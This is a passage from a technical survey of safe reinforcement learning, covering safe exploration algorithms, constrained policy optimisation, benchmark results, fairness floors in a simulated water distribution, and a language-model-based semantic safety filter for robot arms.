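To choose where to measure next, SafeMDP finds the states in the safe set where a good measurement could add new states to the set. It does this by using the upper end of the band, u(s′), in the rule instead of the lower end. Among these states it picks the one with the widest band, takes the shortest safe path there and measures. It stops when none of these states has a band wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

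Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits during the entire run is above the floor. With the same probability, the agent eventually finds every state that it could safely confirm to be above the floor using measurements accurate to within ε. Safe states that can be reached only by crossing unsafe ones stay unexplored.

### A rover on a map of Mars

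Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a real patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25° for safety. The score of a move is the height lost, so climbing gives a negative score. The floor is −tan 25°, or about −0.47 metres. Because the score applies to a move rather than a place, the algorithm treats each move as an extra state.

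Driving downhill never breaks this floor. A crater in one corner was therefore a trap, since the rover could enter it by permitted moves but could not climb out. The researchers compared SafeMDP with four simpler strategies over 525 rounds of measurement:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| Without the return condition | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
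| Without the score test | Crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move |
| Without the search for states that clear new ground | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison supports having both the score test and the return condition, though it covers only one map. It doesn't test the theorem. The proof requires a confidence band of β standard deviations on each side, with β² at least 300γ(log(t/δ))³, where t counts measurements, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ measures how much the measurements can reveal. Even if γ were only 1, a 5% chance of failure would require a band of more than 200 standard deviations on each side by the tenth measurement, and the rover used at most two. The researchers also left the Lipschitz constant out of the score test, relying on the Gaussian process alone. They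 had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration, but a rover on its first visit has no map to tune against.

### Ground that becomes unsafe

In SafeMDP, a state that has passed the score test stays safe. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, consider scores that change over time, such as the sunlight that a solar-powered rover receives near the Moon's south pole. Their rule subtracts a second allowance for the time since the measurement. If the lower end of the band is 3.2, the floor is 2 and the score can fall by 0.4 per step, the state counts as safe for only three steps after the measurement.

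The way back also changes, because states that were safe earlier may no longer be safe. The agent needs a safe state to move to at the next step, but the safe set at that step depends on the safe set at the step after it, and so on. The algorithm avoids this endless chain by using states that the latest bounds already show will be safe one step later.

In 100 randomly generated grids, this method had no failures, while a version that ignored time failed in 36. On a simulated lunar surface based on real images, it took no unsafe actions, while the other version took 17. However, it was so cautious that it recognised only 24% of the states that were actually safe on the lunar map. The method also does not cover hazards that appear suddenly, because it relies on a limit on the rate of change that would not hold for them.

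### Limits that change at every step

Wachi and colleagues (2023) define a *generalised safe exploration problem* in which the cost of each action must stay within a limit b_t that can differ from step to step. The agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. A constant limit gives the ordinary per-state constraint, and the remaining-budget limit described earlier is another special case. They also include a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A limit that holds in every run also holds on average, but it can rule out policies that a limit on the average would allow.

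MASE permits an action only if its predicted cost plus the error allowance is within b_t. If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop, which returns it to its starting state. The action that led to the stop receives a penalty of c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest error allowance among the available actions. Cutting Γ from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore makes the penalty ten times larger. The penalty is small early in training, when error allowances are large and a stop may have been unnecessary.

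The emergency stop replaces the search for a way back, so the agent doesn't need to know where its actions lead. It also ignores the braking problem by assuming the agent can return to its starting state at will, which a car moving at speed can't do. In two simulated navigation tasks with a total cost limit of 20, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. Its final policies earned less reward than those of the other algorithms, which broke the limit.

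### When the agent may miss its target

On sand or ice, a rover may not end up where it meant to go. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's conditions to random movement. The agent may aim for a state only if every state it could land in passes the score test and has a way back. To find the states with a way back, the algorithm keeps those where some action might bring the agent closer to the known safe set and can't take it outside the states that pass the score test. It then removes any state from which a stray move could end somewhere without a way back, and repeats until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the agent gets back with probability 1, though it may need many attempts.

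This works on a grid. In continuous space, Shinde and colleagues give up the guaranteed return and check only where the agent might land, by predicting the score over the whole spread of landing points. They compared both versions with a 2019 method that assumes predictable movement, modified to replan when its next intended state looks unsafe. The percentages are shares of runs:

| Test | Runs | 2019 method: reached goal | 2019 method: broke the limit | Explorer: reached goal | Explorer: broke the limit |
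|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space | 425 | 42% | 50% | 70% | 7% |
| Continuous space, adjustable band | 425 | 48% | 51% | 88% | 10% |

On the grid, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. In continuous space, about 23% of the Explorer's runs neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. The adjustable version narrows the band by 1% whenever the agent finds nowhere new to go, to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. This cut the share of such runs to about 2%, so excessive caution had caused most of them. It also raised the violation rate from 7% to 10%.

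Shinde and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The 2019 method exceeded the tipping limit in 51% of 55 runs, and the Explorer did so in 4%. When the Explorer assumed more randomness, it never exceeded the limit, but the extra caution lowered its success rate from 82% to 76%.

Other researchers don't assume that the agent knows how its actions change its state. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues use Lipschitz continuity to guarantee safety with certainty in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn the part of a system's motion that the designer's model leaves out. A controller in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*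 (2026) plans paths through the regions where its learned model is least certain, subject to the safety constraints.

### The gap between two checked states

A robot in continuous space passes through infinitely many states between the ones it checks, and the score can dip along the way. The Lipschitz constant limits how far. Suppose the robot moves in a straight line of length d from x to z. At a distance a from x, the score is at least f(x) − La, and it is also at least f(z) − L(d − a). The first bound falls along the path and the second rises, so the worst point is where they meet. Setting them equal gives

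lowest possible score = (f(x) + f(z) − Ld) / 2.

If both ends have the same score, the worst point is halfway and the score there can be Ld/2 lower. A planner that checks only the ends must therefore require

f(s) ≥ τ + L · d_max / 2,

where d_max is the longest step. With a floor of 2, L = 0.5 and steps of 1 metre, each checked state needs a score of at least 2.25.

Shinde and colleagues measure danger instead of safety, so a state is unsafe when its value q exceeds a limit q_T. Their planner lowers the limit to q_T − L · d_max / 2. Shorter steps reduce this margin but give the planner more states to check.

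The margin Ld/2 can be too small for two reasons. Shinde and colleagues define distance through the kernel, which puts the midpoint slightly more than half the distance from each end. This error is negligible for short steps. Random movement matters more, because Gaussian noise can produce a step of any size. In their main continuous test, they cut the noise off at three standard deviations, which still allowed an intended step of 0.5 to become a move of about 1.7. A margin based on the intended step would be less than a third of what such a move requires.

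### When scores change faster than assumed

In the line of states, the agent assumed that the score falls by at most 0.5 per metre. If it can actually fall by 1.5, a lower end of 3.2 at state 0 allows a score as low as 1.7 at state 1, so the agent's first step could take it below the floor. If the designer chooses 1.5 to be careful but the score actually falls slowly, state 1 fails the test and the agent may never leave state 0.

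The Gaussian process needs a smoothness assumption of its own. To calculate a valid band, the designer must supply an upper limit on the score function's *norm*, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured what happens when the band is wrong. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function for each of three bands:

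| Band | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Calculated for a 1% failure chance, with the norm set too low at 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Calculated for a 1% failure chance, with the true norm | 0 |

These runs involved choosing settings rather than moving between states, so the rates don't apply to a rover. But SafeMDP's score test uses the same kind of band, and its Mars experiment used the same rule of thumb.

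Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the norm limit from realistic knowledge of a practical problem. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can ensure such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

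Fiedler and colleagues' own solution removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. If a measurement at s′ gives y and the noise is never larger than E, a state s passes when

y − E − L · d(s, s′) ≥ τ.

With a reading of 4, noise of at most 0.3 and the earlier floor and slope, this shows that everything within 3.4 metres is safe. The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to measure next, but a bad prediction can now only waste time. The safety guarantee is certain if L and E are correct, although Fiedler and colleagues don't prove that the agent will explore everything it could. An engineer can often judge a maximum slope more easily than a norm. Estimating the slope from data is harder, because the agent would have to measure only in places it already knows are safe.

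## Can a policy be trained to stay above the floor without a shield?

Training can build the floor into the policy itself, so no other component has to check its actions. This works well on easy simulated tasks but only partly on harder ones. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared eleven training methods on seven tasks, and on four of them every method still broke the safety rule in at least 7% of episodes.

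All but one of the methods below let the agent fall below the safety floor while it learns, so they suit simulators better than real equipment. The exception learns only from past records.

### A large penalty for failure

A designer can subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the agent falls below the floor, then train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. If p is too small, the agent may accept a failure in exchange for more reward. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty can prevent this. Whenever p exceeds a certain threshold, every optimal policy keeps the agent in recoverable states if it starts in one, and earns as much reward as the floor allows.

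The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, bounded rewards and a limit k on how many steps a doomed agent can last before it fails. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and a failure ends the run. An agent that moves from a recoverable state to a doomed one earns at most 1 for that step and at most 1 + γ + … + γ^k from then on. The penalty, seen from the doomed state, is worth at least γ^k p. An agent that stays in recoverable states earns at least 0, so leaving them is the worse choice whenever

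1 + γ(1 + γ + … + γ^k − γ^k p) < 0,

that is, whenever

p > (1/γ + 1 + γ + … + γ^k) / γ^k.

This formula's penalty grows exponentially with k. From a doomed state, the braking car can last longest before crashing if it is at top speed. With a top speed of 30, for example, it may not hit the wall until step 29.

| Top speed | k | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.9 | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
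| 10 | 9 | about 20 | about 12 |
| 30 | 29 | about 227 | about 36 |
| 100 | 99 | about 376,000 | about 174 |

A smaller penalty may also work, but finding the smallest one requires knowledge of the environment that a learning agent doesn't have.

With finitely many states, k always exists, because a doomed agent can't return to a state it has already visited. If it could, it could repeat the loop forever and never fail. In continuous models, there may be no such k. A pencil balanced almost upright will fall, but the closer it starts to vertical, the longer it takes. Massiani and colleagues note that smooth models often predict arbitrarily long survival times even when real systems fail quickly.

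An arbitrarily large penalty is safe in theory but makes learning harder. With a penalty of 376,000 and γ = 0.9, misjudging the chance of an immediate crash by one percentage point shifts the estimated value by 3,760, while the discounted reward of a whole run can't exceed 10. The agent has little chance of learning which safe actions earn more. Massiani and colleagues also warn that a large penalty can hurt exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

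Penalties work better for a floor than for a limit that allows some risk. In the earlier choice between path A, which breaks the floor once, and path B, which never does, any penalty above 4 makes B the better path. If the limit is half a violation on average, the penalty has to be exactly 4, and then A, B and every mixture of them are equally good. An agent that always takes A would then be optimal for the penalised problem but still exceed the limit.

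### Charging only for a new worst moment

Reinforcement learning algorithms are built to estimate sums, whereas a floor concerns the single worst state. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a way to write the worst cost as a sum. Their algorithm, SCPO, adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state. At each step it charges the agent only for the amount by which the new cost c exceeds M:

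D_t = max{c_t − M_t, 0} and M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t, starting from M_0 = 0.

The table applies this to the same two five-state paths, with a cost of 1 − f(s) in each state:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Path A, charge | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Path B, cost | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
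| Path B, charge | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The charges on each path add up to the highest cost on that path. A floor of 0.7 means a limit of 0.3 on that cost, so path B passes and path A fails. No limit on the ordinary total would allow B but exclude A.

SCPO builds on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm for limits on total cost. At each update, SCPO searches among policies that differ only slightly from the current one and whose estimated sum of charges, plus an allowance for error, is within the limit. It picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If no policy qualifies, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the sum of charges.

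Zhao and colleagues prove that an update meeting both conditions keeps the *expected* highest cost within the limit. Because this limits an average, some runs can still break the floor if the highest costs in other runs are low enough.

The guarantee is more useful if the cost is 1 the first time a run falls below the floor and 0 at every other step. The limit then applies to the probability that a run ever falls below the floor.

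One drawback is that after a run's worst moment, further violations of the same size or smaller add no penalty. Another is that most of the penalties the network learns to predict are zero, which makes the rest hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded zeros until they were no more common than the other values. Without that step, a simulated drone earned less reward and its violations did not fall to nearly zero.

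"State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization" (2023) tabulates results for 14 tasks. Its method, SCPO, had the lowest cost per step on all of them, averaged over two training runs. In the tasks with pillars, each step in contact with a pillar had a cost of 1, so the cost per step is the fraction of steps with a violation. With eight pillars, the robot trained with SCPO touched one in 0.24% of all training steps, compared with 1.66% for CPO and 2.12% for an agent with no constraint. It earned about 7% less reward than the unconstrained agent.

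SCPO did not meet the limit of zero in these tests. On a task with eight hazard zones, the average highest cost stayed between 0.01 and 0.05 during training. The proof assumes that each update solves its problem exactly, but the algorithm uses estimates from samples.

### A separate penalty weight for each state

A single Lagrange multiplier penalizes violations equally in every state. A multiplier high enough for the most dangerous states can make the agent too cautious in the others. In 2021, Ma and others trained a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, λ(s), but training oscillated.

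*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the oscillation partly to the weights lagging behind a quickly changing policy, which makes them too low and then too high. The network also spreads errors, because raising the weight in one state raises it in similar states that may be safe.

The 2026 method makes two changes. Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of violations from s onwards. The policy maximises expected reward minus the average, over states, of

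λ(s)F(s) + ½ρF(s)².

The squared term responds to violations immediately, before λ has caught up. The factor ρ grows by 1% at a time while violations remain too high, up to a maximum of 5. The other change is to calculate a target for each weight,

λ_new(s) = max{0, λ(s) + ρF(s)},

and train the network to match it. With ρ = 5, a state with a weight of 2 and F(s) = 0.4 gets a target of 4. The older method adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises λ(s), without controlling how far the weight moves.

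F(s) can't be negative, so under a strict floor the target is never below the current weight. An early overestimate of the weight is therefore never corrected, which makes the policy too cautious. The experiments avoided this by allowing F(s) up to 0.1, which permits a 10% chance of an immediate violation, so the policies were no longer trained to meet the strict floor.

On eight tasks, the new method had the best overall combination of reward and cost, and its training was steadier than with the older weight network. The learned weights around obstacles also rose with the agent's speed, reflecting its braking distance.

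The paper proves that the weights converge and lead to an optimal policy. The proof requires expected reward to be a concave function of the policy and F to be a convex one, so that any local optimum is also global. Neural-network policies generally don't meet that condition.

### Different goals for recoverable and doomed states

In a doomed state, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so a penalty weight there can keep rising without achieving anything. Reachability methods learn to recognise these states and change the agent's goal in them from earning reward safely to only limiting the violation.

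Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for random transitions with an algorithm called RESPO. It estimates φ(s), the probability that even the safest policy will commit a violation from s onwards. After each observed step from s to s′, the estimate moves towards

max{1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, γφ(s′)}.

Averaging over next states causes no error here, unlike in the Bellman equation for V, because the current state's number is always 0 or 1. The discount does make distant dangers look smaller than they are. The policy then maximises

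(1 − φ(s)) × (V_r(s) − λV_c(s)) − φ(s) × V_c(s),

where V_r is expected reward and V_c is expected total cost, both discounted. When φ is 0, this is the usual penalised reward. When φ is 1, reward drops out and the agent only reduces cost.

RESPO uses total cost because the worst cost alone gives the agent no credit for avoiding smaller violations. The estimate φ must also change more slowly than the policy, or it measures the risk of the current policy instead of the safest one. But if φ changes too slowly, λ may become very large in the meantime. In tests, either mistake made the agent overcautious.

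In 2023, RESPO had no violations on a running task with a simulated two-legged "cheetah", and earned more reward than the other constrained methods. It did have violations on a task with buttons to press among moving obstacles, where another method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also tried a standard Lagrange multiplier with a limit of zero, which produced few violations but almost no reward.

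*Safe Score Matching* (SSM) uses the safety value function itself, learned with the discounted Bellman equation. Its policy is a diffusion model, which starts with a random action and refines it over several steps. Training shapes the refinement as follows:

- If the state seems recoverable and the action seems to keep it so, the action shifts towards higher expected reward.
- If the state seems doomed, the action shifts towards a higher safety value.

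A diffusion model can represent separate groups of good actions. For example, a drone facing an obstacle can pass on the left or the right, but a policy that averages the two routes would fly into it. In one test, SSM learned both routes and took either one from nearly the same starting point.

If the learned safety value were never wrong by more than ε, requiring a margin of ε would keep the agent from mistaking doomed states for recoverable ones. Nobody knows how to establish such an ε for a network trained this way, and the experiments used a margin of zero.

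Learning a safety value also depends on having examples of violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, consider robots that learn only from past records. If an operator stopped the robot just before each collision, its last recorded state looks safe, although momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Their method, PROCO, uses a language model to turn a written safety rule into a cost function. It then simulates what would have happened next, using a model of the robot's motion learned from the records. The cost function also marks states near a violation as unsafe, so that the simulation reaches an unsafe state in fewer steps and accumulates less error. Adding PROCO to several existing algorithms reduced their violations.

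### Lowering cost without giving up reward

Safety benchmarks often allow a total cost of 25 per episode. Wagner and colleagues argue that no positive limit is right where a violation would be catastrophic, and that choosing one turns the safety requirement into a tuning parameter. They tested this by raising the limit for existing algorithms from 0 to 15. The algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward, while on the harder tasks they became clearly less safe and gained a modest amount of reward.

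A limit of zero can also lead CPO away from good solutions, because it takes steps that only reduce cost until it finds a policy with zero cost. Suppose a robot can earn reward in a workshop, where one action is dangerous and another is safe. At first it picks between them at random. The quickest way to cut cost may be to stop entering the workshop, so the robot never learns to work there safely.

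SB-TRPO asks less of each update. Let J be the current expected cost and J_min the lowest cost that a small change in the policy could reach. The next policy must satisfy

new cost ≤ J − β(J − J_min),

with β = 0.75 in the main experiments. If the cost is 20 and one update could lower it to 16, the new policy has to reach 17. Within that requirement, the algorithm picks the policy with the most reward, which leaves the robot room to keep visiting the workshop while it learns to avoid the dangerous action.

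With finitely many states and exact updates, this process converges to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version blends a step that raises reward with one that lowers cost. For that version, Wagner and colleagues prove only that sufficiently small steps improve safety, and that they don't reduce reward when the two goals don't conflict.

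### How often trained policies still break the rule

Wagner and colleagues trained every method with a limit of zero, for 20 million steps in each of five runs. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection in which simulated robots avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO and with a Lagrange-multiplier method, TRPO-Lagrangian. "Violations" is the share of episodes with at least one:

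| Task | SB-TRPO: violations | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: violations | CPO: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: violations | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 1% | 7.5 | 1% | 0.96 | 19% | 13 |
| Point robot, push | 21% | 0.43 | 23% | −1.6 | 22% | −0.65 |
| Car, push | 29% | 0.53 | 7% | −1.4 | 11% | −0.21 |
| Point robot, goal | 32% | 2.4 | 14% | −1.5 | 21% | 0.11 |
| Car, goal | 34% | 2.1 | 18% | −0.89 | 25% | 0.29 |
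| Hopper, speed limit | 0% | 860 | 0% | 880 | 40% | 160 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 2% | 49 | 1% | −3.8 | 67% | 21 |

On the hopper task, CPO had a mean cost of exactly zero, the only zero reported for any of the eleven methods, and got slightly higher reward than SB-TRPO. On the four push and goal tasks, SB-TRPO got higher reward, but CPO had fewer violations on three of them. CPO's reward was negative on all four.

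The tests of Safe Score Matching, also on Safety-Gymnasium, report the average number of steps per episode above the speed limit. The other methods include RESPO and RAC, which both use reachability, and CAL, which limits expected total cost:

| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: steps over limit | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
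| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |

SSM's 0.0 is rounded. The spread across its five runs was 0.1, so at least one had some violations. CAL was trained to a limit of 25, so its result partly reflects an easier target. RAC's average combines very different runs. Two of the five broke the speed limit at almost every step, so learning a safety value is not enough by itself to make a policy safe.

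Both papers tested their methods on the swimmer. SB-TRPO earned a reward of 49 and averaged 0.87 steps over the limit per episode. SSM's results were close, with a reward of 45 and 0.5 steps over the limit, but it used a twentieth of the training steps. The average number of steps over the limit can be misleading because it doesn't show how many episodes contained a violation. P3O, which Wagner and colleagues also tested, averaged only 0.22 steps over the limit, but 12% of its episodes contained a violation, compared with 2% for SB-TRPO, whose violations were concentrated in a few bad episodes.

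Violations become harder to remove as they become rarer. If a policy breaks the rule in one episode out of 1,000, a batch of 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no violation, which leaves the algorithm no cost signal to learn from. Wagner and colleagues suspect that scarce cost signals and sampling noise explain much of the remaining gap, because the gap appears with every method they tested. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy goes into use. Zhao and colleagues likewise strongly recommend an explicit safety monitor when using SCPO in safety-critical applications.

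## Can the floor stand for fairness or common sense?

A designer can set a floor for any score, including one for fairness or for common sense about where to carry a full cup of water. How well the floor protects people depends on who defines the score and what the score leaves out.

### Scoring states by a human value

*Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* scores each state with the semantics function f_v for a human value v. It scores a whole path by averaging the scores of its states, because the task has no natural end and an average doesn't depend on the path's length.

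A plan that shares water fairly on average may still leave people without enough for basic needs at some point. The researchers therefore define rules for which moves a planner may make:

| Rule | Condition on every move from state s to state t |
|---|---|
| Local | f_v(t) is the highest score available from s |
| ε-local | f_v(t) is at most ε below the highest score available from s |
| τ-constrained | f_v(t) ≥ τ |

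The τ-constrained rule is the per-state constraint, except that it exempts the starting state. The ε-local rule compares a state only with its alternatives. If ε = 0.1 and the best available next state scores 0.5, the rule allows a move to a state that scores 0.4. A floor of 0.7 rules out both states.

### Four villages and one tanker

The researchers tested these rules on a simulated drought. A tanker carries up to 60,000 litres from a reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. Each drive between neighbouring places takes about an hour, and the tanker must be empty before it can return to the reservoir. People use more water when more is available. In the smallest village, each person uses 4 litres an hour when water is scarce but 100 litres an hour once the village holds more than 350 litres per person.

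The value is equity, and the score is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄).

Here x_i is the water available to person i, n is the number of people and x̄ is the average amount per person. G is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The researchers set the floor on 1 − G at 0.7.

They compared three policies. The greedy policy follows the local rule, so it always moves to the fairest next state. The other two learn by trial and error which moves lead to the highest long-run average fairness, choosing only among moves that the ε-local rule allows with ε = 0.1. One of these two also trains with the floor.

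The algorithm enforces the floor only through a penalty. Whenever a move leads to a state below 0.7, training subtracts a Lagrange multiplier, λ, from the reward. The multiplier starts at 0 and rises as violations occur. Once training ends, nothing blocks a move that leads below the floor. The researchers could not forbid such moves outright because in some states every available move leads below 0.7.

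They also cap λ at the average reward divided by the average share of steps in violation. This cap does not guarantee that a path without violations always beats a path with some, although they state that it does. If the average reward is 0.8 and 5% of steps are violations, the cap is 16. With λ at 16, a path with average fairness 0.90 and violations at 1% of its steps is worth 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, which is more than a path that never breaks the floor but averages 0.72.

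In the main run, the smallest village started with no water, the next smallest with 300 litres per person, and the two largest with 200. The run continued until the tanker had delivered 3 million litres.

| Policy | Average fairness | Drops below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.71 | Many |
| Learned, without the floor | 0.842 | One |
| Learned, with the floor | 0.812 | None |

Looking further ahead brought most of the improvement. The floor then cost 0.03 of average fairness and removed a single drop.

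The greedy policy never visited the village of 25 people. The smallest delivery in the experiments is 15,000 litres, or 600 litres per person in that village. Making that delivery first would lower the fairness score from about 0.943 to 0.936, ignoring what people use in that hour. The villagers would use the excess quickly and be down to 300 litres each within three hours, but the greedy policy looks only one step ahead.

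One run from one starting point is thin evidence, so the researchers also tried 1,000 random starts. They added a policy that had trained with neither the floor nor the ε-local rule, and they repeated the test with ε cut to 0.01, without retraining any policy. The table gives the share of steps below the floor:

| Training | Tested with ε = 0.1 | Tested with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 3.65% | at least 18% |
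| ε-local rule only | about 5.6% | at least 18% |
| ε-local rule and floor | about 5.6% | 3.56% |

With the looser limit, training with the floor did not help. The policy broke the floor about as often as the one trained without it, and more often than the policy trained with neither rule, which also had higher average fairness (about 0.86 against 0.82). The floor-trained policy had the highest average fairness only under the tighter limit, at 0.84, while the others fell below 0.81. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but the evidence comes from one changed setting.

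Even a perfect policy would have violated the floor at times in this test, because each village started with a random amount between 0 and 600 litres per person. If we count only the two large villages, which have 88% of the people, the score is below 0.7 whenever one has more than about four times as much per person as the other. About a quarter of random starts are this unequal, and a full tanker adds only about 60 litres per person to a large village.

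### What a fairness score of 0.7 allows

The Gini index measures how equally people share a resource, not whether they have enough. If every person has 1 litre, the score is a perfect 1. If half the people have 100 litres and the other half have 500, the score is 0.67, which breaks the floor even though everyone is far better off.

The score also drops very little when a small group has nothing. If a share p of the people have no water and everyone else has the same amount, the Gini index is exactly p. A floor of 0.7 therefore allows up to 30% of the people to go without water. The smallest village has about 1% of the population, so leaving it without water lowers the score by about 0.01. When the main run began, 25 people had no water and the fairness score was 0.94.

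A second floor, on the amount of water per person, would fix this. The researchers cite a Spanish rule that sets a minimum objective of 100 litres per person per day, and their states already record how much water each village has per person. A designer could require both a fairness score of at least 0.7 and a reserve of at least 100 litres per person in every village, then use the smaller of the two margins. A state would then fail if all the villages were equally short of water, or if any one village were dry. The main run would start below the floor, so the designer would also need a rule for how quickly the tanker must bring the state above it.

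### Learning the score from comparisons

Instead of choosing a formula, a designer can ask people to compare outcomes and fit a score to their answers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a *value alignment function*. For two paths p and q with total scores A(p) and A(q), they express how much better p serves the value as

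y = e^A(p) / (e^A(p) + e^A(q)).

If the two paths have equal total scores, the probability that p is preferred is 0.5, and if p's total is higher by 1, it is about 0.73. A neural network then learns a score for each step so that the totals reproduce these comparisons.

The method, which learns scores from comparisons between pairs of paths, was tested in two simulations. In one, a firefighter can act for professionalism or for proximity, which means saving lives above all else. In the other, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai for sustainability, comfort or efficiency. On 1,000 new pairs of paths, the learned scores matched the true preference more than 98% of the time for the firefighter and every time for the drivers. The comparisons came from scoring functions written into the simulations, so the result shows that the method can recover a consistent score, but people's answers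 may be less consistent.

A score learned this way can rank paths correctly and still be useless for a floor, because y depends only on the difference between two totals. Suppose the network adds 0.2 to the true score of every state. On paths of 50 steps, every total rises by 10 and no comparison changes, but a state with a true score of 0.5 now passes a floor of 0.7. The experiments avoided most of this problem because the researchers matched the network's output to the scale of the true scores. A designer working with real people would also need some absolute judgements from them, such as which states are only just acceptable.

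Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also let a better score on one value make up for a worse score on another. In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the motorway wins. A floor of −2.0 on efficiency would rule out the motorway. To protect several values, a designer has to give each its own floor before adding the scores.

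The method assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption often fails for fairness, which can mean an equal division of work or a balance between what people give and what they take. The related papers *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study whole societies rather than individuals.

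### From a cup and a laptop to a region to avoid

Robots need a different kind of judgement. An arm that carries a full cup over a laptop hits nothing, so a filter that only prevents collisions allows it. Nobody can list every such danger in advance, but language models have absorbed a great deal of common sense about household objects. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use that knowledge to build a *semantic safety filter*, which works in four steps:

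1. Cameras record the scene, and software builds a three-dimensional map in which each object has a label, such as "laptop".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the held object and of each object in the scene. It answers whether any position, such as "above", is unsafe, whether the robot should be cautious nearby, and whether it may tilt what it holds.
3. Software turns each unsafe position into a region. For "above the laptop", it stretches the laptop's shape upwards past the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result.
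4. A filter based on control barrier functions keeps the gripper out of the region.

The surface supplies the safety score. In its simplest form it is an ellipsoid, and a point at (x, y, z) from the centre has the score

g = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)²,

where a, b and c are half the ellipsoid's width, depth and height. The score is 1 on the surface and lower inside, so the floor is 1. If a is 0.2 metres, a cup 0.3 metres to the side of the centre scores 2.25 and one 0.1 metres to the side scores 0.25. The researchers use a more flexible family of shapes that can also resemble rounded boxes.

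The answers about caution and tilting act differently. Near an object that calls for caution, the filter lowers the rate at which the margin may shrink, in one demonstration to a quarter of the normal rate. The limit on tilting is a penalty in the filter's calculation, so the filter can exceed it when no action satisfies both the limit and the other constraints. The penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, which makes spills less likely but does not guarantee that the cup stays within a safe angle.

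Brunke and colleagues had people steer a real arm by remote control, with 40 trajectories for each type of filter. The table shows the share of time steps that broke any constraint in five of the eight combinations they tested:

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
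| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
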